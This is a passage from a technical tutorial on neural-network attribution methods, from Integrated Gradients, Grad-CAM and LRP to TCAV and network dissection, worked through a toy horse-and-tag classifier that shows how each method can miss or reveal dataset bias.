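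*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noisy copies can cause problems because some have pixel values outside the valid range, and estimates that this accounts for up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.

SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation either. In a tagged horse picture, h + t is 2, and the noise has to push it below 1, where the function slopes. With 20% noise, this happens in about 2 copies out of 10,000, so the average gradient over 50 copies will be exactly 0 about 99 times in 100.

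### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors dealt with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and defines the attribution of feature i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels.

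For the horse-and-tag model, the baseline is a picture with neither feature. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each feature is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1 along the line, so its attribution is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

The two attributions add up to the score of 1, and this is no accident. Write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the score at each point of the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

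g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The two sides are still equal for ReLU networks, provided the line crosses their kinks only at isolated points. Samek and colleagues state that the attributions sum to f(x), but this is true only if the baseline's score is 0.

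A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, compute the gradient at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Multiply the average for each feature by x_i − x′_i.
5. Compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and repeat with more steps if the two differ too much.

Five steps are too few for the horse-and-tag model. The slopes are 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each feature gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 steps, each gets 0.49, for a total of 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so non-linear.

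The method helped them find faults in two of the networks they examined. One network sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and the attributions showed that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The other predicted the activity of molecules. The method gave several atoms identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

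### The axioms and what they settle

Sundararajan and his co-authors tried to compare attribution methods by experiment and gave up, because they could not tell a wrong attribution from a network's odd reaction to a damaged picture. They decided to state the properties that a method should have instead:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
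- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole change in the score.

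The horse-and-tag model can illustrate implementation invariance, since there is more than one way to build it:

- Network A: 1 − max(0, 1 − h − t)
- Network B: max(0, h + t) − max(0, h + t − 1)

Both return min(1, h + t) for every possible picture, so any method that uses only the function's true gradients must give them the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy this axiom, called implementation invariance, and relevance propagation among those that don't.

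Integrated Gradients has all four properties, but so does the same calculation along any other path that moves steadily from baseline to input. In the horse-and-tag model, a path that adds the horse before the tag attributes 1 to the horse and 0 to the tag, and reversing the order swaps these values. Sundararajan and his co-authors single out the straight line by adding a fifth requirement, that features with identical roles and identical values get equal attributions. Only the straight line guarantees this for every function.

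The argument is weaker than it sounds because it considers only single paths. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also meet every requirement, and the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values give 0.5 to each variable. Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", and they favour their method partly because it needs less computation.

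### Black baselines and Expected Gradients

None of the axioms determines the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend one that scores near zero and carries no signal, and for pictures they use solid black. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself, because a picture of an elephant with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can also score near zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would describe the disturbance.

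With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, however much the network depends on it, because x_i − x′_i is 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the heatmap can never highlight the ball. In a search for dataset bias, the heatmap would miss a black watermark for the same reason.

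Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with the whole dataset D. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from it:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) ], with x′ drawn from D and α from 0 to 1

Each sample needs only one random example, one random point on the line and one gradient. A black pixel now gets credit whenever the network responds to the difference between it and brighter pixels in the same position in other pictures. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the network's average score over the dataset.

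The table gives the attributions for a tagged horse picture under several baselines. It uses the test set of 200 pictures from the earlier example.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Horse | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither horse nor tag | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tag without a horse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the test set (h = 0.5, t = 0.52) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every test picture in turn (Expected Gradients) | 0.52 on average | 0.24 | 0.24 |

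The second and third baselines completely hide both the tag and the horse. In both cases, the baseline's score of 1 reveals the problem, so this score is worth checking before reading any heatmap. The average picture fails because it contains half a horse and half a tag, which no real picture does. Averaging the attributions instead of the pictures avoids this.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 measures, each based on keeping or removing the top-ranked features of synthetic data. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of them, mostly by small margins. On one measure, Expected Gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. So most of the gain over plain gradients came from following a path, and the choice of baseline added little on these data.

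### Recent work on baselines and paths

Research since 2025 has mostly refined the baseline, the path, or the way each step divides the score. In medical imaging, a black baseline represents "no disease" poorly. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers counterfactual baselines, which are versions of the patient's own scan altered until the model's prediction is neutral. It proves that if such a baseline changes only the features responsible for the prediction, only those features get credit. This follows almost directly from the formula, since x_i − x′_i = 0 for every unchanged feature. Producing the altered scan is the hard part. As with generated fillings in occlusion, an image generator may keep a hospital's tag and so hide the model's reliance on it.

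*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that having to choose a baseline is an advantage because it makes the question being asked explicit. It also warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur, and that a straight path between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones. The model's gradients there may mean little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about paths from a zero baseline, and illustrates how using a blurred version of the input as the baseline can keep the path within the range of the training data.

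*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the many alternatives to the straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Other methods use a generative model to keep every intermediate picture realistic. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to reduce the computation that Expected Gradients requires. It shows that some ways of sampling baselines are equivalent to weighting the points on a single path, which takes fewer runs.

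*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead examines how methods divide each step's change in score among the input features. Integrated Gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the slopes, while IDGI uses the squares of the slopes. If a step raises the score by 1 and two features have slopes of 3 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and IDGI gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between the methods.

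### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU neuron blocks the signal if the neuron's input was negative. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network instead blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. (Das and Rad's survey incorrectly states that negative values pass through.) *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules, so that a signal passes only if both it and the neuron's input are positive.

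The results are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that they are no longer gradients. As a result, networks A and B get different explanations for a tagged horse picture even though they compute the same function. In A, the single neuron is off and blocks everything, so the horse and the tag each get 0. In B, both neurons are on, but the second receives a negative signal and blocks it, so the horse and the tag each get 1.

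Guided backpropagation also hardly distinguishes between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Like some other methods, it fails tests in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to produce a map that depends clearly on the class. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers check every position in an image for the same small patterns. Each pattern has a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern appears at each position. The feature maps in the last convolutional layer record fairly abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and roughly where they are.

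CAM, an earlier method described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), needs a network that averages each final feature map and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Applying the same weights to the maps before averaging shows which positions produced the score. Most networks don't end this way, and rebuilding and retraining VGG-16 to do so raised its classification error by about 3 percentage points.

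Grad-CAM obtains the weights from the gradient instead, so it needs no retraining:

1. Run the network on the picture and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, each has 14 × 14 cells.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score y^c with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradient over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂y^c/∂A^k_{ij}.
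4. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k).
5. Enlarge the result smoothly to the size of the picture.

The feature maps are the same for every class, but the weights come from the gradient of one class's score, so the map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog". The ReLU in step 4 removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to other objects. Without it, the maps sometimes highlight more than the chosen class.

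The Grad-CAM map is coarse because its grid has only 196 cells for 50,176 pixels. Each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and enlarging the map smooths it without adding information. Selvaraju and colleagues recover some detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, but the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, also has the faults of guided backpropagation.

Step 3 can lose information too. If a pattern supports the class on the left of the picture and counts against it on the right, its average weight may be close to zero. Saturation also remains a problem. Suppose one feature map detects the horse (h), another detects the tag (t), and the layers after them compute min(1, h + t). In a tagged horse picture, every gradient is 0, so every weight is 0 and the map is blank.

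In the ImageNet localisation task, with one guess per picture, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16 were wrong for 56.5% of pictures, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Grad-CAM maps therefore locate objects better than plain gradients do, but this is weak evidence that they faithfully show what the network relies on. If a network recognises water birds by the water, a faithful map should highlight the water, which would count as an error in the localisation task.

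### Vision transformers

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. They cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) follows a common practice for applying Grad-CAM to these models, taking the tokens from a normalisation layer near the end of the network and arranging them in a grid. By that layer, however, a token in the position of the horse's head may carry information from anywhere in the picture.

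The choice of layer also matters. Some transformers compute the score from a separate summary token. In these networks, the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients there are 0 and a map computed from them is blank.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers. It found that the papers often treat adapting these methods from convolutional networks as trivial and don't state important choices, such as which layer they used, the target of the gradient and how they turned tokens into an image. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" heatmaps may therefore have computed different things. Other attribution methods are also difficult to adapt. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods in four families, points out that each family makes assumptions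 about a network's structure that don't hold for newer vision transformers.

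## Passing the output score back through the layers: relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score, whereas gradient methods measure how the score would change if the input changed. Working backwards from the output, LRP divides the share of the score each neuron receives among the neurons that fed it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for convolutional networks.

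The procedure takes about three times as long as running the network once:

1. Run the network forward and keep every activation a_j.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the class score.
3. Split the relevance R_k of each neuron k into shares R_{j←k} for its inputs j, so that Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k.
4. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives, R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance reaches the input features.

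If no relevance is lost between layers, the total is the same at every layer, and the values for the input features add up to f(x). This property, called conservation, lets one add up relevance over regions of a picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the total inside the box around an object with the total outside it to measure how much a model relied on the surroundings.

The heatmap also depends on which output value is propagated back. Samek and colleagues show a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contributed to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive counted against "passenger car" when they instead explained the log of the ratio of that class's probability to the probability of all other classes.

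### Three rules for sharing relevance

Conservation doesn't say how large each share should be. The simplest rule, LRP-0, makes the shares proportional to what each input added to the neuron's sum:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (b_k + Σ_j a_j w_jk) ] · R_k

The constant b_k counts as one more input, so it also receives a share of the neuron's relevance, and this share never reaches the features. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 1 and −1, and no constant. Its output is 2 − 1 = 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and −1.

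LRP-0 produces excessively large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. With inputs of 1.01 and 1, the same neuron outputs 0.01, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 101 and −100. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. If ε is 0.1, the shares shrink to about 9.2 and −9.1. They add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, because ε absorbs the rest.

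The gamma rule favours positive contributions instead. It replaces each weight w_jk with w_jk + γw⁺_jk, where w⁺_jk is the weight if positive and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the constant the same way. With γ = 1 and inputs of 2 and 1, the contributions become 4 and −1, and the shares 4/3 and −1/3. Setting γ to 0 gives LRP-0, and a very large γ makes the shares of negative contributions negligible.

Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and LRP-0 or epsilon elsewhere. They show that the gamma rule works like a smoothed version of the chain rule, so it reduces the noise from shattered gradients in a single backward pass, where SmoothGrad needs dozens. But like guided backpropagation, it biases the result towards positive values, so it understates evidence against the class. The user also has to choose a γ for each layer, and this choice can strongly affect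 the quality of the explanation, according to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022).

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The theory behind these rules starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its slopes there. If the reference point x̃ has a score of 0, then

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

and each term can serve as an attribution. For a whole deep network, a good reference point is hard to find. It should lie close to the input, but not be one of the subtly disturbed pictures that also make bad baselines for Integrated Gradients.

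Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance of neuron k as its activation times a fixed factor, R_k = a_k c_k, and picks a reference point among the activations of the layer below. Each choice of reference point produces a different rule for sharing relevance among the neurons in that layer.

For example, the neuron that computes 2 − 1 outputs 0 whenever its two inputs are equal. LRP-0 corresponds to the reference point (0, 0), where the terms are 1 · (2 − 0) = 2 and −1 · (1 − 0) = −1. The gamma rule with γ = 1 corresponds to (2/3, 2/3), where the terms are 1 · (2 − 2/3) = 4/3 and −1 · (1 − 2/3) = −1/3. This point is nearer to the actual input (2, 1), which is an argument for the gamma rule. But the theory leaves the choice of reference point to the user, so it doesn't single out one rule.

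### Where the methods agree

Samek and colleagues collected results that show when different attribution methods are the same calculation. For a linear model without a constant, f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, these four all give feature i the value w_i x_i:

- occlusion of one feature at a time, with 0 as the replacement
- Shapley values, with absent features set to 0
- Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0
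- LRP-0

For deep ReLU networks without bias terms, LRP-0 at every layer equals gradient times input, because it passes relevance through each active neuron just as the chain rule passes a gradient. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 also reduces to gradient times input. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the score, so the slopes are the same from the baseline to the input, and averaging them changes nothing. Samek and colleagues therefore started Integrated Gradients from several random points near 0.

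Shapley values and occlusion no longer match the others on deep networks. The epsilon and gamma rules match only deep Taylor decomposition.

### One function, two networks

The horse-and-tag model needs constants, because without them its score could not level off at 1. Network B from the discussion of Integrated Gradients computes it as

max(0, h + t) − max(0, h + t − 1)

For a tagged horse picture, the two hidden neurons output 2 and 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. LRP-0 gives the first neuron a relevance of 2 and the second −1. The first neuron passes 1 to the horse and 1 to the tag. In the second neuron's sum, the horse and the tag each contribute 1 and the constant contributes −1, so the horse and the tag each receive −1 and the constant receives 1. In total, the horse and the tag each receive 0, and the constant receives 1, which is the whole score.

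With γ = 1 at both layers, the hidden neurons get 4/3 and −1/3. The first neuron passes on 2/3 to each feature. The contributions to the second are now 2, 2 and −1, so each feature gets −2/9 and the constant gets 1/9. The horse and the tag each get 4/9 in total.

Network A computes 1 − max(0, 1 − h − t). Its only hidden neuron outputs 0 for this picture, so the constant 1 in the output layer receives all the relevance and the neuron receives none.

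| Network | Rule | Horse | Tag | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | LRP-0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| B | Gamma, γ = 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| B | Positive contributions only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | Any of these | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LRP therefore violates implementation invariance, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. In this example, LRP-0 treats the two networks alike, but only because it equals gradient times input, so it also fails under saturation. The gamma rule shows the tag in network B but not in network A, so someone checking for dataset bias would reach opposite conclusions about two models that give the same output for every picture.

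The effect can be much larger. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a network whose class score can't depend on certain parts of the picture. Adding a layer in which the contributions from those parts cancel out doesn't change the function, but a rule that counts only positive contributions then assigns nearly all the relevance to those parts. A small example is the score h + 10s − 10s, where h is the horse and s is a patch of sky that reaches the output through two separate neurons. If h and s are both 1, LRP-0 gives the horse 1 and the sky 0, while the positive-only rule gives the sky 10/11.

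LRP's defenders concede the violation and propose rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it, which they call canonization. For example, many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by fixed amounts after training. Merging each of these layers into the neighbouring convolution leaves the function unchanged and removes an arbitrary difference between implementations. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* takes this approach, and Samek and colleagues also state that LRP needs a network that has, or can be converted to, a standard sequence of layers.

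This answers the objection for batch normalisation but not in general. Networks A and B are already in standard form, a linear layer followed by ReLU and another linear layer, so there is nothing to merge. In network A, the horse and the tag switch the hidden neuron off, but LRP can't attribute this effect to them because it gives no relevance to an inactive neuron. LRP therefore misses part of how network A computes its output, even if two networks that compute differently should have different explanations.

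The constants cause a related problem. Dividing each constant's relevance equally among the neuron's inputs restores full conservation and gives the horse and the tag 0.5 each in network B under LRP-0. But an irrelevant third input with a weight of 0 would also get an equal share of that relevance.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that the standard rules don't cover. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute three lists of numbers for each one: a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into tables Q, K and V, an attention layer computes

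A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where d is the length of a key. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a number, and softmax turns a token's numbers into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the average of all the values under these weights. In an ordinary layer, the weights stay fixed after training. Here both A and V depend on the input, so a rule has to decide which of them deserves the relevance.

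*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used a Taylor expansion for softmax and divided the leftover constant equally among its inputs, but later researchers found such rules numerically unstable. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values, and none to the queries and keys that determine those weights.

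Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules that pass relevance through the attention weights too:

- Products: each of two multiplied numbers gets half of the relevance. This is also their Shapley value if absent factors are set to 0.
- Softmax: an input x_i with output s_i gets x_i(R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j), where the R on the right are the relevances of the outputs.
- Normalisation: layers that rescale a token's numbers to a standard size pass relevance straight through. Doubling all the inputs barely changes such a layer's output, so gradient times input would lose almost all the relevance.

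The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. If two inputs are both 1 and their outputs have relevances of 1 and 0, the inputs get relevances of 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0 rather than 1. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output behaves like a constant.

The methods were tested by removing tokens or image patches in order of relevance. The table gives the area between the curves for removing the least relevant first and the most relevant first, so a larger area is better.

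| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The new attention rules clearly improved the results for the language model. For the vision transformer, nearly all the gain came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, and the attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule for them.

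AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. Switching that neuron off and amplifying a neuron for sweets made the model write about a candy store instead.

### Results since 2025

Later comparisons have made AttnLRP's lead less certain. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models choose between singular and plural verbs, then checked whether each method ranked the verb's subject among the two most relevant tokens. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, AttnLRP did so in 88% of cases and LRP with constant attention weights in 69%. For the small version of GPT-2, LRP did slightly better, with 74% to AttnLRP's 71%, and the rival method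 ALTI-Logit beat both with 87%. Arras and her co-authors, who include developers of LRP and AttnLRP, could not explain why the model families differ. The test is also valid only if models that pick the right verb use the subject to do so.

They also simplified the computation. One can write a product ab as 0.5ab + 0.5ab and tell the software to ignore the second term when it computes gradients. The output stays the same, but the gradient halves, so ordinary gradient times input follows AttnLRP's rule for products. With similar changes elsewhere, AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the original software.

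Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier versions of LRP lost the relevance of this information. New rules that keep it reduced one error measure by 14.5% on Llama 2, and relevance from positions alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP on several measures. Results on vision transformers were mixed, and the new method did slightly worse than AttnLRP in half of the tests that removed the most relevant patches first. Its last step discards negative values, so the values in the finished heatmap don't add up to the output score either.

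The problem of implementation invariance returned with the rule for products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes this as (2 × 3) × 4, repeated halving assigns relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12 to the factors 2, 3 and 4. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Merging batch normalisation layers doesn't solve this. The paper suggests treating larger blocks of the attention layer as one unit, but leaves this to future work.

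They also compared heatmaps with the effect of removing one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and only 0.22 for AttnLRP, which suggests that the softmax rule introduces errors. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, but its correlation was about zero for both short and long reviews. Removing one token at a time is occlusion, which gives both the horse and the tag a score of 0 in a tagged horse picture, so a low correlation with it doesn't prove that a heatmap is wrong.

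So far, each new type of layer has needed its own propagation rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove this need by attaching rules to the basic operations that software records to compute gradients, so that the same code can run on different architectures.

*CRANE* (2026) uses the transformer rules to find neurons that matter for one language, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies them while a model is running to reduce false statements. Both papers describe relevance as conserved from layer to layer, although AttnLRP's softmax rule does not guarantee this. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language models' mistakes, acknowledges the loss of strict conservation but uses AttnLRP because it judges the method more faithful than the alternatives.

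## Explaining with concepts instead of pixels or words

A heatmap shows which part of an input affected the score, but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, as an example. The heatmap highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head. It doesn't show whether the network responded to their colour or shape, or how much the plumage affected the score.

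People are bad at judging from a heatmap which concept a network relied on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the picture itself. Fifty people used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad heatmaps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings put the two in the right order only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

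### Concept vectors and TCAV

Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped":

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and some random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations f_l(x) of one layer l.
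3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v_C.
4. For each picture x of the class k, calculate how fast the class score rises when the activations move in that direction: S_C(x) = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v_C. Here h_k is the part of the network that computes the score from layer l.
5. Calculate the share of the class's pictures X_k for which this sensitivity is positive: TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S_C(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

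Suppose a layer has two neurons. The activations of striped pictures cluster around (3, 4) and those of random pictures around (0, 0), with the same circular spread. The concept vector is then (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). If four zebra pictures have gradients of (1, 1), (0, 1), (2, −1) and (1, −2), their sensitivities are 1.4, 0.8, 0.4 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the signs, so it would be the same if the positive sensitivities were a thousand times smaller.

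Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one layer.

In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. TCAV also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used image classifiers. A heatmap could at most have highlighted the person wearing the apron.

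But TCAV only tests the concepts someone thinks of, so a developer who doesn't suspect copyright tags won't collect examples of them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may choose the wrong concepts. The examples collected for a concept can also be biased. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped pictures by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, which suggests the vector partly represented business suits.

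### When concepts occur together

Correlated concepts can make a TCAV score completely wrong. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change its answer, but TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.

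The horse-and-tag example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has one neuron for the horse and one for the tag, and the model's score is h, the activation of the horse neuron. Since every horse picture in the dataset has a tag, a user might collect tagged horses as examples of "tag". Their activations are (1, 1), and those of random pictures with neither feature are (0, 0), so the concept vector is (0.71, 0.71). The gradient of the score is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 0.71 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1. A linear classifier can detect the tag from this layer, but the model doesn't use it.

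TCAV gives the opposite error for the original model, min(1, h + t). The model uses the tag, but its gradient is zero in a tagged horse picture, so the TCAV score is 0. Pasting tags onto pictures of every kind would change the concept vector to (0, 1), which would fix the first error but not this one.

Goyal and colleagues propose changing the concept in the input and measuring what happens to the output. They define the causal concept effect as

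CaCE(C) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every picture and leaving everything else alone. This differs from selecting the pictures that already have it. In the test set of 200 pictures, the average score of the model that reads only the horse is 0.96 for tagged pictures and 0 for untagged ones, a difference that comes entirely from the horses. Adding or removing tags doesn't change its score, so the causal effect is 0. For the model min(1, h + t), adding a tag raises the score from 0 to 1 in the 100 pictures without a horse and does nothing in the others, so the effect is 0.5. Both answers are right, but if the average covered only horse pictures, the second would be 0 too.

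Replacing a male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to produce such pairs of images. They warn that the model can learn the same correlations as the classifier and, for example, add cars when it is supposed to add bicycles.

The problem also arises with text. *CausaLM* (2020) considers texts about politicians, where the choice of politician affects both the adjectives and the rest of the text. Comparing texts with and without positive adjectives therefore mismeasures the effect of the adjectives. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) uses a two-stage regression to remove the confounding information from the concepts.

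### What single neurons respond to

Another way to find concepts is to start with the network's neurons and work out what each one detects. Activation maximisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron's activation is as high as possible. For an output neuron, the result is a prototype of that neuron's class.

These synthetic pictures are weak evidence of how a neuron responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a six-neuron circuit whose output neuron responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a donut under activation maximisation. One neuron in the circuit detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic picture and switched the output neuron's behaviour accordingly. When they manipulated the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from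 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that unmanipulated networks process synthetic pictures along largely different paths from photographs.

Network dissection uses real pictures instead. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours to objects. For each unit of a convolutional layer, they marked the regions M where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions L labelled with a concept:

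IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The overlap is the number of pixels M and L share divided by the number that either covers, with both counts summed over the pictures. If M and L each cover 100 pixels and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold.

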